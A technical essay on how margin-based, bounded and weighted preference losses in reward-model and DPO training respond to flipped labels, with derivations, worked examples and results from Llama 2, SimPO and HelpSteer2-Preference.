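# Margin-based and bounded preference losses as protection against mislabelled comparisons

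## Mislabelled comparisons and how preference training fits them

In preference training, developers tune a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Each preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Some pairs are flipped, meaning that the worse response is labelled chosen, and training on them moves the model in the wrong direction. Researchers have proposed several changes to the training loss that affect how far the model moves. Some require the model to prefer the chosen response by a set amount, some stop rewarding a preference once it is large enough, and some scale a pair's influence by how much confidence its label deserves. All of them depart from the same logistic loss, which handles flipped pairs rather badly.

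### From comparisons to a loss

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, a network that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they optimise the language model against those scores. The preference data can run to millions of pairs. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons of its own for its Llama 2 chat models and added 1.5 million from other datasets, according to its report *Llama 2* (2023).

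Labels can also come from another language model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, showed Google's PaLM 2 a text with two candidate responses and recorded the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2". They ran each query twice, reversing the order of the candidates the second time, because a response's position affects the model's preference. They estimated that this labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human annotation.

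To turn comparisons into scores, both kinds of pipeline usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden true reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

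A difference of zero gives a coin toss, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training a reward model $r$ then means choosing its parameters so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss on a single pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma(g), \qquad g = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

The gap $g$ is the model's current score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. It is always something the model has learned, and it can be negative.

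Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. The derivation starts from the objective of the third step, which is to maximise reward while paying a penalty, with coefficient $\beta$, for drifting away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for that objective has a closed form: the reference model's probability for a response, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by a normalising constant that depends only on the prompt. Solving this for $r$ expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, and the constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. What remains is the implicit reward,

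$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and the DPO loss is again $-\log \sigma(g)$, with the gap now computed from implicit rewards. Training usually begins with the policy equal to the reference model, so every gap starts at exactly zero.

### Where the push is largest

The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is short, because $\sigma'(g) = \sigma(g)\,(1-\sigma(g))$:

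$$\frac{dL}{dg} = -\frac{\sigma'(g)}{\sigma(g)} = -(1-\sigma(g)) = -\sigma(-g)$$

The size of this derivative, $\sigma(-g)$, is the pair's gradient weight, which measures how strongly training on the pair raises its gap at that moment. The weight is 0.05 at a gap of +3, 0.5 at zero, and 0.95 at −3.

This weighting is sensible on clean data because it concentrates training on the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. But midway through training, the model may have learned enough from the other data to score the better response in a flipped pair higher. Because that response is labelled as rejected, the gap is then negative and the gradient weight is close to 1. The more strongly the model favours the better response, the harder the loss pushes it towards the wrong ranking. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, call this an aggressive weighting strategy and note the risk when the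 label is incorrect, although they allow that it may help on clean data.

A small minority of flipped pairs can contribute most of the push during training. Suppose that one pair in ten is flipped and that the model ranks every pair correctly by a distance of 3. The clean pairs contribute 0.9 × 0.047, or about 0.04, of total push, and the flipped pairs contribute 0.1 × 0.953, or about 0.10. That is more than twice as much from a ninth as many pairs. If the model could not tell the two groups apart, so that all the distances had to change together, the pushes would balance at a distance of 2.2 and the ranking would stay correct. But large language models can often tell individual training examples apart, and the pushes do not balance in this way for a pair that the model can adjust separately.

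### No finite best gap

Suppose that many annotators judge the same two responses and a share $q$ of them picks the first. If $g$ is the first response's score minus the second's, the average loss is $-q\log\sigma(g) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-g)$. Its derivative is $\sigma(g) - q$, which is zero when

$$g = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The best gap is 1.4 with eight votes out of ten, 4.6 with 99 out of 100, and infinite with a unanimous vote. Most preference datasets hold one label per pair, which gives the same infinite best gap as a unanimous vote. The gradient weight shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers the loss further. Azar and colleagues' IPO loss addresses this problem by giving the gap a finite target. Lee and colleagues avoid it by training their reward model on PaLM 2's probabilities instead of hard labels, since a label of 0.6 against 0.4 has a finite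 best gap of 0.4.

All of this holds whether or not the label is right. For a flipped pair, the loss falls towards its minimum as the model becomes infinitely confident in the worse response. Training undoes a correct ranking much faster than it builds an equally large wrong preference. Suppose one pair's gap can move freely, at a speed equal to its gradient weight. If the gap starts at 3 in favour of the better response, it reaches zero after about 4 units of training time, then takes a further 22 to reach 3 in favour of the worse one. Real gaps share parameters and do not move freely, but the asymmetry is a property of the loss.

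Overfitting to flips has two parts: the model fits the wrong labels more closely as training continues, and its quality on held-out prompts or pairs falls. Evidence for only one part is not enough, because held-out quality can fall for other reasons and a memorised label may do no wider damage. Meta trained the Llama 2 reward models for a single pass over the data because it had found that longer training could lead to overfitting, but it did not attribute this to wrong labels in its report. Liang and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they flipped labels on purpose and found that DPO's win rates were generally lower after two or three passes than after one. They also compared DPO's loss on flipped and clean pairs in a summarisation dataset. The two distributions were similar, and the difference between them narrowed from the first pass to the second. Memorisation would produce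 this pattern, but they measured the second-pass losses against a new reference model, the one produced by the first pass, which resets the difference and makes the narrowing suggestive at best.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier observation that neural networks learn general patterns first and fit noisy examples later. Its method uses the model's judgement from early in training to estimate which labels are likely to be flipped.

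### Kinds of label error

The noise rate is the share of pairs whose labels are flipped. Two datasets with the same noise rate can pose different problems, depending on which labels are flipped.

Most theory assumes symmetric noise, in which every pair's label flips with the same probability, regardless of the pair's content or difficulty. This describes an annotator who sometimes clicks the wrong button. Liang and colleagues adopt it as the standard assumption for learning from noisy data.

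Other errors concentrate on near-ties, where the two responses are almost equally good. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, simulate these errors with two kinds of annotator, both based on a "gold" reward model that stands in for the truth. The first chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule, with the reward difference divided by a temperature. The second adds Gaussian error to each score and then picks the higher, which imitates an imperfect reward model. On Reddit summaries, Gao and colleagues use a temperature of 0.9 to reach a 20% noise rate with the first annotator. At that temperature, the rule flips a pair whose rewards differ by 0.5 about 36% of the time, and a pair whose rewards differ by 4 about 1% of the time. Symmetric noise at the same overall rate would flip each pair 20% of the time.

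Near-tie flips distort training less than symmetric flips on clear-cut pairs. A model that judges a near-tie well has a gap only slightly below zero on the flipped pair, so the gradient weight is near one half, and learning the wrong order matters little when the responses are nearly equal. When a symmetric flip lands on a clear-cut pair, such a model gives it a weight near 1 and learns to prefer the clearly worse response.

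Systematic errors depend on the content being compared. For example, annotators may favour longer answers, or reward a harmful answer for being helpful. Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, model the observed labels as a mixture in which most pairs follow the true preference and a fraction follows a biased one, such as "longer is better". *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes random errors with mean zero, which cancel as data accumulate, from a bias that is a function of the input, which does not.

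The reasoning about gradient weights also fails when labelling errors are systematic. Once a model has learned that longer answers win, a flipped pair with a long, poor chosen response has a positive gap and a small weight, so its loss doesn't distinguish it from a correctly labelled pair. Correctly labelled pairs in which a short answer won now get the large weights. A loss that protects the model by discounting labels it disagrees with would therefore discount these correct labels.

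### Error and honest disagreement

The definition of a flipped pair assumes that one response is worse. That may not be true when competent people disagree because they want different things from an answer. In that case, a minority label is a fair sample of real opinion.

The Bradley-Terry model already has room for this. If the true preference probability is 70%, three annotators in ten will choose the other response without any mistake. Researchers differ over how to count those three. Gao and colleagues treat every label that contradicts the gold reward model as noise, including the labels that the Bradley-Terry rule itself produces. Xu and colleagues separate two stages: an annotator first forms a judgement according to Bradley-Terry, with probability $p$ of favouring a given response, and then some outside disturbance flips the label with probability $\varepsilon$. The chance of observing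 a label for that response is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

Only the second stage counts as error, but the labels alone do not show how much of the disagreement comes from each stage. A 70% majority can arise from $p = 0.7$ with no flips, or from $p = 0.9$ with a quarter of the labels flipped. To tell these cases apart, Xu and colleagues have to assume that flips depend on measurable features of the pair, such as response length.

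### Where "20 to 40 percent" comes from

Liang and colleagues write that many studies have observed preference noise of 20 to 40%, whether the annotators are humans or language models, and cite seven papers. One of these, by Gao and colleagues, gives the same range and itemises it in a table, and the other six are the table's sources. Almost every figure in the table is 100% minus an agreement rate.

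| Noise rate in the compilation | What the source compared | Agreement in the source |
|---|---|---|
| 19–37% (people, MT-bench) | Two human labellers | 81% without ties, 63% with ties |
| 15–34% (AI, MT-bench) | GPT-4 and a human labeller | 85% without ties, 66% with ties |
| 22–36% (AI, Chatbot Arena) | GPT-4 and a crowd voter | 87% without ties, 64% with ties |
| 22% (AI, Reddit summaries) | PaLM 2 and the human label | 78.0% |
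| 28–31% (AI, Anthropic dialogues) | PaLM 2 and the human label | 72.1% harmless, 69.1% helpful |
| 41–42% (AI, Meta's data) | GPT-4 and Meta's annotators | 58.6% helpfulness, 58.1% safety |
| 35.5–36.8% (reward models, Meta's data) | Meta's reward models and its annotators | 64.5% safety, 63.2% helpfulness |

Only the first row is about human labels. It comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), in which 58 people compared six models' answers to the 80 questions of MT-bench, a test of conversational ability. These labellers were mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues counted as experts, although Gao and colleagues describe them as crowd workers. The upper figure of 37% includes cases in which one person declared a tie and the other did not, which cannot happen in a dataset that forces a choice.

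The lower figure, 19%, is the rate at which two people disagreed, and they can disagree when only one of them is wrong. If every question had a right answer and both labellers erred independently at the same rate, 81% agreement would imply an error rate of about 11% each. The true rate could be higher if they tended to make the same mistakes, for instance because both favoured long answers. Labellers choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so 81% is less reassuring than it sounds. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports 83% human agreement on MT-bench, but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.48. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, and 0.8 is the usual threshold for reliable data.

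Some of the disagreement looks like error. When a labeller's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the labeller GPT-4's judgment. Labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. A fluent explanation can also lead people to abandon a sound choice, so 34% is a rough guide to the share of these disagreements that were labeller mistakes.

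The rows for AI labels show how often a model disagrees with a human label, which may itself be wrong. On Reddit summaries, PaLM 2's 78% agreement with human labels was slightly above the 73–77% that earlier researchers had estimated for agreement between human annotators, although Lee and colleagues had kept only summaries on which the human annotator was highly confident. Agreement fell to 62.7% when the smallest PaLM 2 model was the judge. The lower bound of 22% does not match its source, because GPT-4 and Chatbot Arena voters agreed 87% of the time without ties, which would make the bound 13%.

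The remaining entries, between 21 and 35%, also concern reward models. They come from Munos and colleagues, Cui and colleagues, and Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) in *SLiC-HF*. The rate at which a reward model mispredicts held-out human labels is a noise rate only if that model then does the labelling. It is a poor measure of how many of the human labels the model trained on were wrong.

A small comparison from outside the compilation also suggests that annotators' training matters. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), specially trained annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels on 64% of 209 pairs, while annotators hired from the general public agreed on 44%. "Same" was allowed as an answer. Because the comparison measures agreement with GPT-4, the difference could reflect shared conventions as much as accuracy.

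No entry in the table checks labels against an independent truth, so 20 to 40% is better read as a range of disagreement rates than of noise rates. Liang and colleagues recommend discarding the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, but they explain why that works by citing a noise rate of 20 to 30% from Gao and colleagues.

In these sources, disagreement is concentrated on pairs of nearly equal quality. Meta's annotators also rated how much better the chosen response was. On pairs marked "significantly better", the safety reward model agreed with the safety annotators 94% of the time, and the helpfulness model agreed with the helpfulness annotators 81% of the time. On pairs marked "negligibly better / unsure", both rates dropped to about 55%. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the quality gap between the two models being compared widened.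 But experimenters who flip 20 or 40% of labels at random also corrupt the clear-cut pairs, on which a flip gets the largest gradient weight.

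## What an added margin does to a flipped pair

The simplest change to the logistic loss subtracts a number $m$, the margin, from the gap:

$$L = -\log\sigma(g - m)$$

*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives this form for the reward models of Llama 2 and UltraRM, with an extra coefficient that scales the margin. Offset DPO and SimPO make the same subtraction in losses that train the language model directly. With a positive margin, the gap in favour of the chosen response must exceed $m$ before the loss falls below 0.69, which is the plain loss at a tie. Many papers also use "margin" to mean the learned gap.

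The effect of the margin $m$ on a flipped pair follows from the formula alone, regardless of how $m$ is set. The relevant experiments used ordinary preference data without deliberately flipped labels.

### The push at every gap

The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is $-\sigma(m-g)$, so the gradient weight is $\sigma(m-g)$ instead of $\sigma(-g)$. A pair with gap $g$ gets the weight the plain loss would give at $g-m$. Since $\sigma$ is increasing, a positive margin raises the weight at every gap, for clean and flipped pairs alike. The weight still shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so a margin does not cap the gap.

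For example, with $\beta = 1$, a model might favour the better response in a flipped pair by 2. The label marks the other response as chosen, so the gap is −2. If training on the wrong label continues until the model favours the worse response by 2, the gap becomes +2.

| Gap on the flipped pair | $m=0$ | $m=1$ | $m=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (model favours the better response) | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
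| 0 (model is indifferent) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| +2 (model has learned the wrong label) | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The margin makes little difference in the first row, because the plain loss is already pushing at close to its maximum of 1. In the last row, a margin of 1 more than doubles the push and a margin of 3 multiplies it by six. The plain loss pushes only weakly by then, but the loss with a margin of 3 still pushes the model toward the error almost as hard as if the model had barely begun to learn it.

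Under the plain loss, training slows down as the model learns the wrong ranking from a flipped pair, and a large margin removes most of that slowdown. Suppose again that the gap moves freely, at a speed equal to its gradient weight. Without a margin, the gap takes 2.9 units of time to climb from −2 to zero and another 8.4 to reach +2. With a margin of 1, the two stages take 2.3 and 4.4 units, and with a margin of 3 they take 2.0 and 2.3.

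DPO normally starts in the middle row, with the weight of one half that *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives for every pair. A margin of 1 raises that starting weight to 0.73, which at first amounts to a higher learning rate. The middle row also describes a near-tie that the model judges well. Under a margin of 3, a flipped near-tie gets a weight of 0.95, almost as much as a flipped clear-cut pair, so the margin removes part of what made flipped near-ties comparatively harmless.

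### The influence of one flip

A wrong label does two kinds of damage at once, since it adds a push in the wrong direction and takes away the push that the right label would have supplied. Let $d$ be the model's score for the better response minus its score for the worse one. The right label pushes $d$ up with weight $\sigma(m-d)$, and the wrong label pushes it down with weight $\sigma(m+d)$. The influence of the flip is the difference between the two gradients:

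$$I(d) = \sigma(m-d) + \sigma(m+d)$$

Without a margin, the influence of a flip is $\sigma(-d)+\sigma(d)$, which equals 1 for every $d$, so a flip changes the gradient by the same amount however strongly the model favours one response. With a positive margin, the influence lies between 1 and 2. In the running example, where $d=2$, it is 1.22 for a margin of 1 and 1.72 for a margin of 3. It is largest at $d=0$, where the model favours neither response, reaching 1.46 and 1.91 respectively.

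In learning theory, the constant influence of the plain loss is called linear-oddness. *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016) defines a loss $\ell$ as linear-odd when $\ell(x)-\ell(-x)$ is a linear function of $x$, and shows that such losses are approximately robust to label noise. The logistic loss is linear-odd because the difference is $-x$. Adding a margin makes the difference nonlinear, so the result no longer applies. This doesn't prove that the new loss handles noise worse overall.

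The extra influence has a probabilistic explanation. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) adds random error to each response's score, drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve). The noisy score of the chosen response then exceeds that of the rejected one by more than $m$ with probability $\sigma(g-m)$, which is the Bradley-Terry model when $m=0$. With a positive margin, the loss treats each label as evidence that the chosen response won by at least $m$, although the annotator may have reported only that it won. If the label is wrong, the model is therefore trained on a stronger false claim than the one in the data.

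The margin adds a third possible outcome, in which neither response wins by $m$. The probability of this outcome equals the amount by which $I(d)$ exceeds 1. It is largest for pairs the model rates as near-ties, so the margin amplifies flips most on those pairs.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) note in *SimPO* that such a term is also called the "home advantage" in Bradley-Terry models of sport. The comparison is imperfect because the fixture list settles who plays at home before the match, whereas in preference training the margin counts against whichever response the annotator picked. In a flipped pair, the annotator picked the worse response, so that response has to beat the better one by $m$, and training pushes it up harder as a result.

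### The best gap when one comparison in five is flipped

Suppose that the model must score a large group of equivalent comparisons alike, and that a share $\varepsilon$ of their labels is wrong. The two pushes balance when

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m-d) = \varepsilon\,\sigma(m+d)$$

With $x = e^{d}$, $a = e^{-m}$ and $k = (1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, this becomes the quadratic equation $ax^2-(k-1)x-ka=0$, whose positive root gives the best gap. For $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the best gap is $\log 4$, or 1.39, without a margin, 2.15 with a margin of 1, and 4.10 with a margin of 3. For large margins, the best gap is close to $m + \log\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, so each further unit of margin adds about one unit to the gap.

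The better response still scores higher in every case, because at $d=0$ the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones whenever they are in the majority. But the margin distorts the model's confidence. Without a margin, the gap matches the 80% of labels that are correct. With a margin, the gaps of 2.15 and 4.10 imply under Bradley-Terry that 90% and 98% of annotators would choose the better response. The plain loss recovers the correct share because it is a true likelihood, as the derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows. The loss with a margin is not a likelihood of two-way labels, because the probabilities it gives the two possible labels sum to less than 1.

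If 90% of people truly prefer a response and some labels are then flipped, the plain loss settles on too small a gap. A margin would enlarge the gap, but by an amount that depends on $m$ and not on how many labels are wrong, so it would restore the correct gap only by chance.

The case for a margin is stronger when clean and flipped pairs are considered together. In the earlier example, one pair in ten is flipped and the model ranks every pair correctly by a distance of 3. Under the plain loss, the flipped pairs supply 69% of the total push. A margin of 1 reduces their share to 48%, and a margin of 3 reduces it to 18%. The flipped pairs were already pushing at nearly full strength, so the margin mostly increases the push from the clean pairs, which had almost stopped contributing. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that, in real data, keeping well-ranked pairs active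 can help to counteract pairs that the model ranks against their labels.

This benefit is temporary, because the revived clean pairs keep widening the gaps. In this example, the balance point moves from 2.2 without a margin to 3.1 with a margin of 1 and 5.1 with a margin of 3. When training reaches that point, the flipped pairs again supply half of the push. The margin doesn't help with a flipped pair that the model can adjust separately, and only makes the model memorise the wrong label faster.

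As the margin $m$ grows, the loss approaches the straight line $m-g$ and every pair's gradient weight approaches 1. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) proves that a linear loss is essentially the only convex loss unaffected by symmetric noise. A logistic loss with a finite margin is convex but curved, so it never has this property exactly. A linear loss also has no best gap, even when labels conflict, so it needs some other limit on how far the model may move.

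### Two conditions under which a margin could protect

The first condition is that the margin is smaller, or negative, on pairs whose labels are likely to be wrong. A small positive margin pushes a flipped pair less hard than a large one does, but still harder than the plain loss. Only a negative margin reduces the push below that of the plain loss. With $m=-1$, the weights in the standing example fall to 0.73 at a gap of −2 and 0.05 at +2, and the influence of the flip falls from 1 to 0.78.

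The logistic formula allows negative margins, but methods that use margins often rule them out. Amini and colleagues point out that their loss coincides with the older softmax-margin loss only when the offset is non-negative, because the softmax-margin loss uses a cost that cannot be negative. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) divides a total margin among the pairs according to a probability distribution, with less for ambiguous pairs. Probabilities cannot be negative either, so the lowest margin a doubtful pair can get is zero. The method can protect such a pair from a large fixed margin, but the ordinary logistic loss still applies to it.

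Whether a margin protects against flipped labels depends on how developers identify doubtful pairs. If an annotator accidentally picks the wrong response in a clear-cut pair and then rates the difference as large, the wrong label gets a large margin. A quality score obtained independently of the label can do better. If it rates the rejected response higher, the score difference is negative, and a formula that keeps the sign gives the pair a negative margin. Flips on near-ties are easier to handle, since almost any measure of preference strength will give them small margins.

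Estimates of preference strength also contain errors. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses labels that state which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference. To imitate annotators' errors, its experiments flipped these labels more often when the two strengths were close, and the paper reports that the method remained robust. This result is encouraging for adaptive margins, but it concerns errors about which preference is stronger and doesn't show what happens when the preference itself is reversed.

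Face recognition offers a precedent for setting the margin from the model's own output. *ExpFace* (2025) trains a network to place images of the same person close together and measures each image's angle from that person's centre. It sets a large margin near the centre, where clean images lie, and a small one at the edge, where the few noisy ones lie. Preference training could likewise use a small margin for pairs with a strongly negative gap. However, this would also reduce the margin on hard pairs with correct labels, where the negative gap is a mistake that training should fix.

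The second condition is that the margin improves generalisation enough to outweigh the stronger push on flipped pairs. A model that learns better general rules from the correct labels may judge new prompts better, even if it fits some wrong labels more firmly. Meng and colleagues cite a known result that a larger margin usually helps classifiers when training starts from random parameters. Preference training starts from a capable language model, so the result may not apply. Meng and colleagues found that as the margin grew, accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose, while the win rate in a chat benchmark rose at first and then fell.

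This evidence comes from ordinary preference data with an unknown noise rate. It may reflect a net benefit with some labels wrong, but it can't show how that benefit changes as the number of wrong labels grows. Also, if the held-out labels contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, learning those errors raises a model's measured accuracy.

Too large a margin can sharply lower a model's win rate even without added flips. Fan and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with SimPO and had GPT-4 judge the results. On data in which the two responses had similar scores, the win rate was 49.5% with a margin of 1, 46.9% with a margin of 3 and 3.2% with a margin of 6. On data with large score differences, the win rate rose only from 30.2% to 31.5% as the margin increased from 1 to 6.

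Fan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the data, but they also used different scales. SimPO multiplies the average log-probability per token by $\beta$, so the effect of a margin depends on $\beta$, which they set to 2 for the first dataset and 10 for the second. A margin of 6 therefore required a difference of 3 per token on the first dataset, which makes the chosen response's tokens about 20 times as probable on average as the rejected response's. On the second, it required a difference of 0.6, or a factor of 1.8. Part of the collapse may reflect the much larger difference required on the first dataset.

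### Margin, finite target and pair weight

A margin is easy to confuse with two other changes to the loss, a finite target and a pair weight. A finite target is the gap at which the loss is smallest, so training shrinks any gap that exceeds it. A pair weight scales a pair's loss according to confidence in its label. The table applies each change to the standing example. A negative push reduces the gap.

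| Loss on the pair | Push at gap −2 | Push at gap +2 | Best gap for a single pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: $-\log\sigma(g)$ | 0.88 | 0.12 | Infinite |
| Margin of 1: $-\log\sigma(g-1)$ | 0.95 | 0.27 | Infinite |
| Finite target of 1: $\tfrac12(g-1)^2$ | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Pair weight of 0.5: $-0.5\log\sigma(g)$ | 0.44 | 0.06 | Infinite |

The sizes in the third row depend on the scale of the squared loss, so only their signs and ratio are informative. IPO uses this kind of squared loss, which limits how firmly the model can learn a wrong label. But the target for a flipped pair still has the wrong sign, and the gradient towards it grows without bound as the model more strongly favours the response that is actually better.

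A ceiling is a gentler variant that stops the push above a certain gap without pulling anything back. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds one to DPO, at a gap of at most 3.8 and lower when the reference model is uncertain. The paper reports training Mistral-7B for up to ten passes and testing it on 22,267 factual questions. After eight passes, the model gave 2,409 wrong answers at 95% confidence or more with ordinary DPO, compared with 1,559 with the ceiling. These errors are the model's false statements, not flipped labels, so the experiment shows that limiting the gap can restrain overconfidence, which is only part of the problem. In the standing example, the ceiling would not change the push at −2.

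The choice between pulling back and just stopping can matter a great deal. Fan and colleagues' method uses a squared loss but almost switches off its push beyond the target. Their Llama 3 model won 57.5% of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, after correction for answer length. The figure was 57.2% with the push switched off completely and 21.7% with the full pull-back. The pull-back undoes good separation on clean pairs, but it would undo part of the error on a flipped pair that has overshot the target. The experiment had no deliberately flipped pairs, so it mainly measures the harm on clean pairs.

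A pair weight comes closest to what protection against flips requires, because it can reduce the push by the same factor at every gap. A margin reduces it unevenly. Halving the push at −2 would take a margin of −2.24, which would also cut the push at +2 by 88%. Some methods multiply the gap by the weight instead of the loss. With a factor of 0.5, the push is then 0.37 at −2 and 0.13 at +2, which is weaker than the plain loss's push at −2 but slightly stronger at +2.

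Weights can also depend on how well the model currently agrees with the label. *FocalPO* (2025) changes the loss so that the push is greatest for gaps near zero and falls off on both sides, which reduces the weight of pairs whose labels the model strongly contradicts. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures agreement between model and label by $\tanh(g/2)$, which runs from −1 to 1. The flipped pair scores −0.76 while the model still favours the better response, which clearly marks the label as suspect. Once training on the wrong label has moved the gap to +2, the score is +0.76 and the pair looks as reliable as a correctly labelled one.

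## Llama 2: margins and weights from annotators' stated confidence

An annotator's rating of a pair is fixed before training begins, so it can't drift as the model learns a wrong label, as a weight based on the model's own predictions can. Meta used such ratings to set margins in Llama 2's reward models, and NVIDIA later used similar ratings as pair weights. Either method could limit the damage from flipped pairs if annotators gave low ratings where they were most often wrong. The training experiments in this section all use ordinary human labels without deliberate flips, so they measure general accuracy, not resistance to label errors.

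### How Llama 2 turned ratings into margins

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and rated their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The scale mostly records how far apart the responses seemed rather than how sure the annotator was, since someone can be certain that a difference is slight. Only the lowest rating includes uncertainty, and it also covers tiny differences that the annotator was sure about.

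For a pair with rating $k$, the loss in *Llama 2* subtracts a margin that depends on the rating:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(g - m(k)\big)$$

Meta added the margin so that the reward model would score responses further apart when they differ more, and did not present it as protection against wrong labels. It tried two sets of margins on the helpfulness reward model and measured how often each version agreed with held-out human labels.

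| Rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small margin | Accuracy, large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

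Both sets of margins raised overall accuracy by about half a point. The gain was largest on pairs rated "significantly better", which Meta considers the most important for improving the chat model. On the "negligibly better / unsure" pairs, accuracy rose by 0.5 points with the small margins and fell by 0.2 points with the large ones. Those pairs have a margin of zero in both settings, so any real change must come from larger gradients on the other pairs. When the reward model scores both responses equally, the large setting gives a "significantly better" pair a gradient weight of 0.95, compared with 0.50 for an unsure pair, so near-ties have relatively less influence on the model.

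Most of these differences are close to the likely sampling error. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 weekly batches. The batches covered both helpfulness and safety, so the helpfulness test set has at most 14,000 pairs. An accuracy of 62.5% on that many pairs has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. Testing every version on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, but the results have only one figure per setting and no error bars.

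The ablation cannot show whether the margins protect against flips, because Meta did not vary the noise rate and the held-out labels contain the same kinds of error as the training labels. None of Meta's margins is negative, so no flipped pair gets a weaker push than it would under the plain loss. The margins can therefore protect only by giving confident pairs more influence relative to doubtful ones.

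### Scores with two peaks

Meta also plotted the scores that each reward model gave to responses in the test set. With a margin, the scores moved towards the extremes and formed two peaks, and the effect was stronger with the large margin. Some spreading is unsurprising, because a margin trains the model to leave a wider gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses.

Meta warned that reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), which it used to train its chat model, can be sensitive to this change, and it recommended work on calibrating the scores. Wider spacing could also worsen the effects of wrong labels. If a reward model has learned from flipped pairs to prefer a bad kind of response, more extreme scores give the language model a larger reward for producing it. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because it depends only on which response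 scores higher.

### Llama 3 drops the margin

Meta removed the margin from its next generation of reward models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the decision to diminishing improvements as the data grew, but gives no figures. Part of the reason may be that a growing share of the data had a margin of zero. In Llama 2's data, the share of pairs with the lowest rating, which had a zero margin, rose sharply as the chat model improved and its responses became harder to tell apart.

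The Llama 3 team still filtered out pairs with similar responses before training the reward model. This amounts to giving near-ties a weight of zero, which discards their wrong labels along with their correct ones. It protects against mislabelling more strongly than the margin does, because the margin leaves the plain loss in place for the least certain pairs.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents the margin as a variant of the standard reward-model loss and notes that Llama 3 dropped it. Lambert also describes projects that collect graded ratings but reduce them to two-way labels before training the reward model.

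### NVIDIA's comparison of margins and pair weights

The ratings can multiply the loss instead of shifting the gap. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared the two uses on the same data. Their annotators rated the chosen response as slightly better, better or much better, which gives a preference strength $k$ of 1, 2 or 3. The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with three losses and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must score the better of two responses higher. In a second round, they started from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, which scored 93.0 by itself.

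| Loss | Formula | RewardBench, from scratch | RewardBench, from the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $-\log\sigma(g)$ | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(g-k)$ | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | $-k\log\sigma(g)$ | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss had the highest overall score in both rounds, and the margin loss was level with the plain loss or slightly ahead of it. When trained from scratch, the margin model scored higher than the plain one on safety (94.6 against 90.5) but lower on reasoning and on "Chat-Hard", which contrasts good responses with great ones. The scaled loss's lead is not decisive. Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each loss and chose the checkpoint to report by its RewardBench score, so part of a one-point lead could come from selection.

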